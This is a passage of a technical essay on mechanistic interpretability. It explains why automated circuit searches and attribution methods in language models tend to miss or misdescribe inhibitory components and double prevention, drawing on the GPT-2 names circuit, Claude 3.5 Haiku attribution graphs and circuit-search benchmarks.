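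Layer order can produce something closer to an interruption. Suppose a head in layer 5 writes a vector that opposes a feature, so a unit in layer 7 that would have responded to the feature does not activate. In layer 10, another head cancels the vector, and later layers can read the feature again. The suppression affected the layer 7 unit before the layer 10 head ended it. The hardware normally runs layers one after another, so this order is also an order in time.

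The network still differs from the gun in two ways. The catch presses on the spring the whole time the gun is cocked, whereas a vector in the stream does nothing between one reading and the next. And the spring uncoils as soon as the catch moves, but the unit in layer 7 runs only once, before layer 10, so it can't respond to what happens there. Layer order therefore puts events in sequence, but it doesn't provide a process that something holds back and then releases.

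A prevention can be interrupted more naturally while a model generates a reply, because the model runs one forward pass for each new token. In Kazei's experiment, for example, many of Qwen3-1.7B's replies began as refusals and then gave the right answer. If some component ended the refusal partway through, it interrupted a prevention, and Skow would count it as a cause of the answer. The known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku keep a refusal from starting, so they would not count as causes on that basis, although the answer may depend on them just as much.

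## Why circuit searches leave inhibitory parts out

Researchers have to find a double preventer before they can ask whether it is a cause. They often look for circuits with automatic searches, which score a model's components or connections by their effect on a task and keep the ones that score highest. These searches tend to leave out inhibitory parts, and the usual checks on a circuit don't always reveal the omission.

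### A smaller circuit that looked better

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for the names task partly by its faithfulness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, and C the circuit running with every other head ablated. A faithful circuit has a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model reaches 3.56 and the 26-head circuit reaches 3.10, a difference of 0.46. A simpler circuit without the negative heads or the backup heads differs from the full model by only 0.1.

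A search that minimized only the miss would select the simpler circuit. But the comparison doesn't isolate the two negative heads, because the simpler circuit, which has only 13 heads, also lacks the eight backup heads and three of the heads that detect the repeated name. Removing just the negative heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, 0.51 above the full model's. Removing the other eleven must bring it back down to either 3.46 or 3.66 (the published score ignores the direction of the miss). The simpler circuit comes close to the full model because the parts it omits push in opposite directions.

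The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's with the negative heads and 0.51 above it without them, so removing them barely changes faithfulness. A search that rewards a high logit difference would favour removing them.

Wang and colleagues used a second test, completeness, to expose omissions that faithfulness misses. Suppose a model has two identical paths to an answer, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of the paths is perfectly faithful. The test therefore knocks out the same heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model. A circuit is complete if, for every set K chosen from its own heads,

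|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. If K is the one path that the circuit contains, the circuit stops working while the full model carries on with the other path.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so the researchers tried three kinds: random sets, whole classes such as the Name Movers, and sets that they built up step by step to make the gap between the circuit and the full model as large as possible. The simpler circuit failed on the first two kinds because the full model did much better than it did after the same knockouts. The full circuit passed on both. On the third kind, both circuits had large gaps, up to 3.09 for the full circuit, so neither is complete.

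The simpler circuit's failure is better evidence about the backup heads than about the negative heads. Without the Name Movers, the full model still has backup heads that copy "Mary", but the simpler circuit has none. Testing what the negative heads contribute to completeness would require a circuit that lacks only the two negative heads.

### Four runs of the model

A made-up case shows how a search can miss a double prevention entirely. Something drives C to 5. B would lower C by 4, but A silences B. The table compares this case with two others in which C also starts at 5.

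| Arrangement | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A silences B, which would take 4 from C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A adds 4 to C directly, and B does nothing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A adds 4 to C, and B adds 4 only if A is missing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Removing B alone changes nothing in any of the three cases. Double prevention and direct promotion give different results only in the fourth run, when both A and B are removed. If A works by silencing B, removing A has no effect once B is gone, but removing a direct promoter still lowers C. The fourth run can also reveal a mixture of the two. Suppose A adds 1 to C and also stops B from subtracting 3. C is then 5 with both in place, 1 without A, 5 without B and 4 without either. The drop from 5 to 4 comes from losing A's direct contribution, and the further drop to 1 comes from losing the double prevention.

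A search that removes one part at a time gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0, so it keeps A and drops B. But testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it, which now includes B. C then stays at 5 with or without A, so a search that goes on to discard unnecessary parts will also discard A. The remaining circuit contains only the part that drives C, and it is perfectly faithful.

The completeness test catches this mistake only while the circuit contains A but not B. Removing A then leaves the circuit at 5, while the full model falls to 1. Once the search has dropped both A and B, the circuit passes, because the test removes only parts that the circuit contains, and removing the driver takes both the circuit and the full model to 0.

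In the recent paper *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking how much the output changes, partly because results from a small sample of sets K can be unreliable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a similar measure, under which a circuit is complete if ablating it leaves no more performance than ablating everything would. The made-up circuit passes this test too, since C falls to 0 without its driver. The test can also miss omitted parts whose effects cancel. If a search leaves out one part that adds 1 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 1, the model still scores 0 after the circuit is removed.

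### Effects that cancel

Most searches average each component's score over many prompts. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest averages 0, although it affects every answer. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small comes close to this on ordinary text, where it harms the prediction almost as often as it helps.

The same problem occurs within a single task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a competition between circuit searches. One team found that some connections scored positive on some samples and negative on others. It recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and filtered out connections whose sign was unstable. Arad and colleagues suggest that this made the circuits behave more like the full model. However, the sign of a suppressing head's effect depends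 on whether it attends to the right answer or to a rival, so this filter could remove an important inhibitor from the circuit for any task that includes both situations. Averaging the size of the effect instead, or separating the two kinds of prompt first, would avoid this.

Searches that use gradients can also miss double prevention on a single prompt. Measuring every connection exactly takes a separate run for each, so attribution patching estimates the effect as

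(change in the component's output) × (slope of the task score with respect to that output)

In the example above, suppose A is 6 and B outputs 4 − A if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Removing A raises B from 0 to 4 and lowers C from 5 to 1. But with A at 6, the input to B is −2, well below the threshold, so a small change in A affects neither B nor C. The slope is therefore 0, and so is the estimated effect of removing A.

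Integrated gradients, the attribution method from the image experiments, avoids this by averaging the slope as A falls from 6 to 0. The slope is 0 between 6 and 4 and 1 between 4 and 0, so the average is two thirds, and multiplying by 6 gives the true effect of 4. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing circuit searches and found that a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients generally performed best. The result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from handling inhibition better, because a single slope is unreliable for any curved or thresholded response.

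### Silent features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

a(s) · w(s,t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s,t) is the weight between them on that prompt. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position, out of as many as 30 million, and the graph shows only those.

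On the Michael Jordan question, the graph can omit both links of the double prevention. If a "can't answer" feature is inactive, it has no node, so the graph can't show the known-answer features inhibiting it. The feature's effect on the output is its activation times its weight, 0 · w, which is 0 however large the weight is. In an image classifier, a dog snout that is missing from the image gets no attribution for much the same reason.

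Lindsey and colleagues found the circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin and looking at features that were active on at least one of them. Ameisen and colleagues expect such comparisons to be important in future work, but they point out that a researcher must already suspect what the model is suppressing to choose a suitable second prompt. One of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that they let researchers explore without such a hypothesis.

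The scoring formula that Arora and colleagues use shows why a second prompt helps. Their method works with MLP neurons instead of learned features. When they have pairs of prompts, a neuron's score is

(its value on the first prompt − its value on the second) × (slope of the logit difference with respect to the neuron)

In the made-up case, B is 0 on the first prompt. If B is 4 on the second prompt, where A is missing, its score for C is (0 − 4) × (−1) = 4, which correctly counts B's inactivity on the first prompt as adding 4 to C. For unpaired prompts, Arora and colleagues replace the second value with 0, so B's score becomes (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0.

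A circuit of around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reportedly had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on a test of subject–verb agreement. It could still be missing inhibitors, because a circuit that has lost a double prevention can pass both the faithfulness and completeness tests.

Looking at weights across all prompts, instead of activity on one, can reveal connections to features that are silent on a given prompt. But many of those weights are interference between unrelated features. One way to remove the interference is to keep only weights between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this would discard important inhibitory weights, because a feature that reliably silences another is never active at the same time as its target.

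### Frozen attention

Attribution graphs also hold the model's attention weights fixed, which makes the connections between features simple to calculate but leaves out inhibition that works by shifting attention. In GPT-2 Small, for example, such a graph could show the Name Movers copying "Mary" but not how the S-Inhibition Heads had shifted their attention towards that name. Arora and colleagues' main scoring method also freezes attention.

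Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial solution in July 2025. They write the score that a head gives to a position, before softmax, as a sum over pairs of features, one from the position it is attending from (the query side) and one from the position it might attend to (the key side):

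(activity of the query feature) × (activity of the key feature) × (weight for the pair)

Other terms cover constants and whatever the features fail to capture. When the term for a pair of features is negative, that pair reduces attention to that position.

In one of their examples, Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow. The model has "concordance" heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance" heads, which do so when they don't. Together, the yellow and banana features raise the concordance heads' score and lower the discordance heads', while the red and banana features do the reverse. When the researchers weakened a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

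This could be partly double prevention, with the match between yellow and banana keeping the discordance heads from producing a "No". But the intervention changed both kinds of head at once, so the change in the answer doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing all four combinations of steering each kind of head or leaving it alone would help separate their contributions.

The new method can still miss inhibition that comes from competition between positions. Suppose a head gives two positions a score of 3 each, so each gets 0.5 of its attention. If a negative term lowers the second score to 1, the first position's share rises to 0.88. None of the terms for the first position has changed, so a researcher who looks only at those terms will find no explanation for the increase. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms for every position, but say they have no automatic way to pick out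 the important inhibitory ones.

### Ranking by the size of the effect

The simplest way to avoid dropping harmful parts is to rank components by the size of their effects, regardless of sign. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that keeping the connections with the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but lose those that matter because of their negative effect. The paper also describes a cleaning step that can undo the benefit of ranking by size. After selecting connections, the search deletes every node with no incoming or no outgoing connections. If the search omits B's connection to C because it scores 0, B has no outgoing connections, so the search deletes B and the connection from A to B, however high that connection scored.

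The two scores in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark treat negative components differently. Both start from the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the average of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance, CMD, is the average of |1 − f|, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything that strongly affects its behaviour, including parts that hurt.

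A made-up model with four components shows how the scores work. The components' effects are +4, −3, +2 and +1, which add up to the full model's logit difference of 4. The table shows f as the circuit grows from one component to four.

| Order in which components join | f at each size | Average f (CPR) | Average distance from 1 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful first: +4, +2, +1, −3 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
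| Largest first: +4, −3, +2, +1 | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two helpers, then largest: +4, +2, −3, +1 | 1, 1.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.06 | 0.19 |

The first order has the best CPR because it leaves the inhibitor until last. CMD penalises this order for overshooting, but it also scores the second order worse than the third, even though the second correctly ranks the inhibitor as the next most important component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that identifies a strong negative component will include it early, which lowers f and makes the CMD worse.

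Competitors chose connections differently for CPR and CMD. For a high CPR, Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept connections with consistently positive scores, because CPR penalises negative ones. For CMD, they filled part of the circuit with the most positive connections and the rest by size, as in the third row. They tuned the proportion for each model and task. Adding this mixture to their sign filter improved the CMD in five of six settings and left the sixth unchanged.

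Published results show how much the choice of score matters. Arad and colleagues report these values on the names task for one scoring method, attribution patching with integrated gradients over the model's inputs.

| Model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.01 |

The two columns can't describe the same circuits, because if f averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20, not 0.04. The same scoring method must have led to different sets of circuits, one that greatly outperforms the full model and another that closely matches it. A researcher looking for inhibitory parts should start with the set that closely matches the full model.

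A CPR above 1 is also hard to interpret as an amount of inhibition. The benchmark replaces the components outside a circuit with their values on an altered prompt that usually has a different answer. Suppose a negative head subtracts 1 from the logit of "Mary" on the original sentence, and 1 from the logit of "John" on an altered sentence where "John" is right. Leaving the head out of the circuit removes the first effect and adds the second, so the logit difference rises by 2, whereas switching the head off would raise it by 1.

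Some searches learn which connections can be removed while keeping the output close to the full model's, instead of ranking them. Mueller and colleagues tested one such method, Uniform Gradient Sampling, which reached a CMD of 0.03 on the names task with GPT-2 Small. It was less competitive on CPR, which they found unsurprising because the method preserves the model's behaviour and doesn't look specifically for helpful parts. This makes the method more likely to keep an active inhibitor such as head 10.7, but it doesn't protect a silent B if B's replacement value is also 0.

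### Noising and denoising

Most searches use noising, which starts with the model running normally and replaces the values of some parts with those from an altered prompt. Denoising starts with the altered prompt and restores parts to their normal values. Chen and colleagues explain the difference using three kinds of connection into a component. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

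Noising finds every input to an AND gate, because removing any one of them changes the gate's output. It can miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate, because the remaining inputs can keep the gate on. Denoising finds every input to an OR gate but may miss inputs to an AND gate. Both procedures find the inputs to an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and label each connection by which procedure found it.

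They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 Small with three kinds of search, comparing circuits with equal numbers of connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone, so the combined circuits contained more of what the model relied on. The combined circuits were about as faithful and varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 connections on the names task, the average number of connections on which two circuits disagreed fell by about 5, 22 or 90, depending on the search.

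Denoising should help find redundant inhibitors. If either of two heads is enough to silence B, removing just one from the normal run leaves B silent. In an altered run where both heads are off and B is active, restoring either one silences B, which reveals that head's effect.

Chen and colleagues define no gate for inhibition. In a double prevention, B is active only if a threat, T, is present and A is absent. Suppose T and A are both active in the normal run and the altered prompt turns both off. Noising removes parts from the normal run, where removing A activates B but removing T does nothing, so it finds only A. Denoising restores parts in the altered run, where only restoring T activates B, so it finds only T. The labelling rule would then assign A's connection to an AND gate and T's to an OR gate, although both belong to a single gate, "T and not A". Chen and colleagues acknowledge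 that other gates exist, such as XOR, and that their method can't identify them.

A better altered prompt would turn off A and leave T in place. The question about Michael Batkin does roughly this, because it lacks the familiar name but keeps the chat format that activates the "can't answer" features. Setting the known-answer features to their Jordan values in the Batkin run should suppress the "can't answer" features, which tests the first link. Putting the Batkin values of the "can't answer" features into the Jordan run tests the second link. In this case, the choice of prompt pair matters more than the choice between noising and denoising.

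### Activating silent parts and removing several at once

Activating a silent feature, as Mueller recommends, is no longer technically difficult. With the *circuit-tracer* software library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), users can set any learned feature to a chosen value, at any layer and token position, without finding a circuit first. The library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The difficulty is choosing which of millions of silent features to activate. Activating B also tests only whether B can lower C, not whether A kept B silent.

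Ameisen and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice by ablating active features and looking for silent ones that were "one ablation away" from being active. With about a hundred active features per position, a 20-token prompt would require around 2,000 runs, far fewer than trying every silent feature. In the made-up case, removing A raises B from 0 to 4, so this search would find B and connect it to A. A second experiment could then set B to 4 while leaving A in place and check whether C falls.

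This search would miss a feature that either of two inhibitors can silence alone. The "can't answer" features would be an example if known-answer and known-entity features could each silence them. Removing parts in pairs could catch such a feature, but the number of pairs grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and 2,000 active features form about 2 million. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the combinations get larger.

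Joint tests are still needed even when single effects are measured more precisely. Mueller and colleagues included a small model whose true circuit they knew. Exact patching of one connection at a time identified the circuit's connections with an AUC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, while the best approximate method reached 0.81. The exact method may have scored poorly because it was so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples. But they also point out that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

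Joint ablation is therefore more practical for testing a suspected double prevention than for finding one. Other components may still respond and confuse the result. When Kamath and colleagues changed attention on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating, as in self-repair. But freezing everything else would hide a double prevention. If the experimenter removes A and holds B at its original value of 0, B never becomes active and C stays at 5. The experimenter has to keep any backups fixed while letting B respond to the loss of A.

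## How inhibitory parts come to be described wrongly

When a search keeps an inhibitory part, researchers still have to work out what it does. Several published descriptions of such parts are too narrow, and some are wrong.

### A role seen on one task

Wang and colleagues named head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small a Negative Name Mover because it lowers the score of the right name in their test sentences. The right answer in those sentences, such as "Mary", is also a name, a word already in the text, and the word the model is about to predict. A head that lowered the scores of words with any one of these properties would have looked much the same.

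On random strings and ordinary web text, the head turned out to suppress copying in general, not just the copying of names. McDougall and colleagues conclude more broadly that a component can seem to follow an algorithm for one task while carrying out a more general pattern. Wang and colleagues had also tested the head on random strings, but the name they chose for it suggests that it specializes in names.

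Researchers can misdescribe heads that promote words in the same way. Head 19.15 in GPT-2 Medium can promote a word that is not in the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is", the head attended to the country and raised the score of its capital. In two other tasks, the head copies names and colours respectively, so it appears to copy whatever it attends to. Those tasks could not have revealed that it does more than copy, because their answers always appeared in the prompt.

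A label can also be too broad. Researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this on 150 examples of varied text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from the names task and may still be accurate there.

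### A verdict that depends on the text and the measure

The same suppression can be harmful on one set of texts and useful on another. Suppose a model gives a repeated word a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, and a head subtracts 1 from the repeated word's logit. The probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40. The table shows the loss.

| | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
|---|---|---|
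| The repeated word is right | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| The rival is right | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| Average if the repeated word is right 99% of the time | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Average if the repeated word is right half the time | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The 99% row resembles the names task, where the model nearly always prefers the right name, so the head can do little except make the prediction worse. The last row is closer to the web text on which head 10.7 is useful. With these numbers, the head lowers the average loss if the repeated word is right less than about 70% of the time.

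A head's apparent effect can depend on the measure used, even on the same text. In the last row, the head lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong words by 1 in half the cases and raises it by 1 in the other half. The average change is 0, so the head appears to do nothing by this measure, although it reduces the loss by 0.21. Counting helped and harmed predictions can also mislead. McDougall and colleagues report that heads 8.10 and 9.5 of GPT-2 Small make the prediction worse on most completions, yet their average direct effect is beneficial.

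A logit difference also depends on which wrong token the researcher picks for comparison. In a made-up case, "Mary" has a logit of 5, "John" has 3 and "the" has 4. A head that attends to both names, but more to "John", subtracts 1 from "Mary" and 2 from "John".

| Measure | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" minus "John" | 2 | 3 |
| "Mary" minus "the" | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.67 | 0.49 |

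By the first measure the head helps the right answer, and by the other two it hurts.

This could matter for the real task, because "John" typically has a probability of only one or two percent there. The right name averages 49%, with odds of about 35 to 1 over "John", and roughly half of the total probability goes to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of its prompts for this task right, while in Wang and colleagues' test the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The prompts may differ, but a stricter score could also explain the gap, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word first.

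The classification of head 10.7 should stay the same for most comparison tokens, because the head lowers the logit of "Mary" itself. The classification of head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium, which lowers the logit of the repeated name, depends more on the comparison token. If the head lowers only that logit, its direct effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "the" would be 0.

### Names that suggest the wrong mechanism

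S-Inhibition Heads are named for inhibiting the Name Movers' attention to "John", but a reader could easily think they reduce the logit of "John" directly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes them as "responsible for suppressing the wrong one", meaning the wrong answer. This is true of the eventual effect, since the Name Movers copy "John" less, but it leaves out how the heads produce that effect.

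The difference affects which experiment a researcher would run. Someone who expects the S-Inhibition Heads to directly lower the logit for "John" would remove the part of their output along that name's output direction. This would probably change little, since these heads did not stand out when Wang and colleagues measured direct effects on the logits. A better test is to ablate the S-Inhibition Heads while holding the Name Movers' attention at its original values. If the heads work by redirecting attention, most of their effect on the names should disappear.

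The distinction is less clear for individual heads. In GPT-2 Medium, inhibition head 12.3 also writes against the token it attends to, while the other two inhibition heads do not. Merullo and colleagues judged this head's direct effect on the logits too small to explain the improvement they got by redirecting the inhibition heads. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues list head 8.10, one of the four S-Inhibition Heads, among the negative heads because it makes the model's predictions less concentrated. An S-Inhibition Head can therefore lower logits directly on some texts, even if it helps on the names task mainly by moving attention.

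### A "subject suppressor" that lowers the other name

Haklay and colleagues studied whether an AI agent could describe the parts of a circuit by itself. They built the agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits, including the one for the names task. The agent could inspect a head's attention, convert the head's output into token scores, and replace that output with its value on another prompt. It revised its hypotheses as results came in, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged the descriptions by matching each to one in the original research. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude was given a fixed set of results and could not run further experiments.

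Both systems might have done well because Claude could already recall the published findings, so the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5 to describe the names circuit from memory. Claude correctly described the S-Inhibition Heads as reducing attention to the subject. GPT-5 called head 10.7 a "subject suppressor" that attends to the subject's name and directly lowers its logit. It also described the S-Inhibition Heads as lowering that logit directly, and mentioned their influence on the Name Movers only as a further effect.

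The measurements contradict GPT-5's account of head 10.7. The head attends much more to "Mary" than to the first "John", and replacing its direct contribution increases the model's preference for "Mary". If the head had mainly been lowering the logit for "John", replacing its contribution would have reduced that preference. GPT-5 correctly described the head as lowering the logit of the token it attends to, but it named the wrong token and so got the head's effect on the task backwards.

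Someone who knew only the head's name and the task could make the same mistake, because a suppressing head in a circuit that finds the right answer would seem to suppress the wrong answer. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium does suppress the wrong answer.

Haklay and colleagues present both models' answers as evidence of memorisation. GPT-5's answer looks more like a mixture of memory and guessing, since it contains several correct head numbers but assigns some of them plausible but false roles. The researchers also found guessing without recall when Claude did not recognise a published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, yet often produced a high-level account similar to the published one. They conclude that anyone who compares an agent's explanations with published work must allow for both memorisation and informed guessing. The small number of well-studied circuits makes the problem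 worse.

To test whether the systems used their experimental results, the researchers mixed the results on the names task with scrambled versions. Accuracy dropped substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the performance. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude relied on memory or because it could still recover the pattern. The reported accuracy is an average over all the heads in the circuit, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions of the two negative heads depended more on memory than those of the other heads.

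Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published labels. They swap the QK weights of two heads, and separately their OV weights, and measure how much each swap changes the model's output. If the two heads do the same job, the output should change little. The researchers average the two changes to get a distance between the heads, then check whether heads in the same group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for GPT-2 Small's names circuit scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups.

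For inhibitory heads, the two distances would be more informative reported separately than averaged. Two heads might both write against whatever they attend to but attend to different names, so swapping their OV weights would change little while swapping their QK weights would change a lot. A small distance can also mean that neither head matters much on the chosen prompts, or that later components make up for the swap.

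### Effect, mechanism and function

"Head 10.7 suppresses names" could be a claim about a measured effect (removing the head raises a name's score), a mechanism (the head writes against the name) or a function (training kept the head because it does so).

Ablation or path patching can establish that a part has an effect. A claim about that effect is complete only if the researcher specifies the text, the measure, any comparison token, and the replacement value, which serves as the default for judging the part. The researcher should also state whether later components could respond.

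A negative effect doesn't show that a component works by suppression. Haklay and colleagues instructed their agent that if replacing a component's output makes a token more probable, the component had been "interfering with or suppressing" that token's prediction. But a component can also make a token less probable by raising a rival token's logit, or through LayerNorm. If its output increased the residual stream's standard deviation by 5%, LayerNorm's scaling would reduce a logit of 15 to about 14.3, even if the component wrote nothing along that token's direction.

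Head 24.5 of Llama-7B, for example, belongs to a group of "value fetcher" heads in the box-tracking circuit, which are supposed to retrieve the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested the group on 500 prompts. In 18% of cases, replacing this head's value with one from another prompt raised the right object's probability by at least 1%, which they interpret as a sign of suppression. But in 66% of cases, the head's own output favoured a wrong object from the prompt over every other token. The head may therefore be promoting wrong objects rather than directly lowering the right one's logit. Recording its direct contribution to each object's logit would help to show which it does.

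To establish a mechanism, a researcher has to examine what a component reads and what it writes, and then change one of the two. When Merullo and colleagues forced head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours, the head lowered those colours' scores, which is good evidence that it lowers the score of whatever it attends to. To test a claim that one part silences another, a researcher can use the four-run test to check whether the first part's effect depends on the second.

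One mechanism can have opposite effects on a task. Haklay and colleagues reproduce the published account of Pythia-160M's names circuit, in which heads 8.9 and 9.5 both lower the score of a token that the model already predicts. Head 8.9 is called a "positive" copy-suppression head because it lowers the score of the wrong name, and head 9.5 is called a "negative" one because it lowers the score of the right name. These labels describe the heads' effects on this task, and a different text could reverse them.

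Claims about function need evidence from training, because what a head does after training may not be why it formed. McDougall and colleagues suggest, for example, that head 10.7 may have begun to suppress related words only after it formed for another reason. They add that "calibration heads" would be a misleading name if such heads formed to stop naive copying.

Copying developed before suppression in the Pythia models, but that order doesn't show that copying caused suppression to develop. A stronger test would be to train otherwise similar models on text where copying rarely leads to errors and check whether the suppressing heads still form. To learn why training keeps a head that already exists, a researcher could change the training text partway through training and see whether the suppression fades.

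Haklay and colleagues gave their judge a description of head 10.7 that combines all three kinds of claim: the negative heads reduce confidence, they write against the names they attend to, and they may help the model to hedge. A judge could match an agent's answer to this description on the basis of any one claim, even if the agent had the others wrong.

### Several explanations for one circuit

Even careful experiments may fail to narrow the possible mechanisms to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activity, and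 found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

The researchers ignored interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, such as replacing a variable h with 1 − h, so these numbers don't come from renaming presence as absence.

They also began from two algorithms and searched the same network for units that could be carrying them out:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

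For both algorithms, some units passed a strict causal test. The test replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value on another input, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the outputs still agree. In total, 159 assignments of units to the two algorithms passed perfectly.

Prevention happens at different steps in the two algorithms. When A and B are both 1, the first algorithm has an active "A or B" signal that would make the output 1 if the "A and B" signal did not block it. In the second algorithm, A blocks the route from B and B blocks the route from A, so no active signal reaches the last step to be blocked there. A researcher who found only one of these explanations could report a preventer that is absent from the other.

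Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control it. Having several is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know whether one part really prevents another. The researchers found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They suggest stricter causal criteria, including a causal justification for leaving components out, and testing an explanation in several complementary ways.

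It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, but training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so their size suggests they have more competing interpretations, while their range of tasks suggests fewer.
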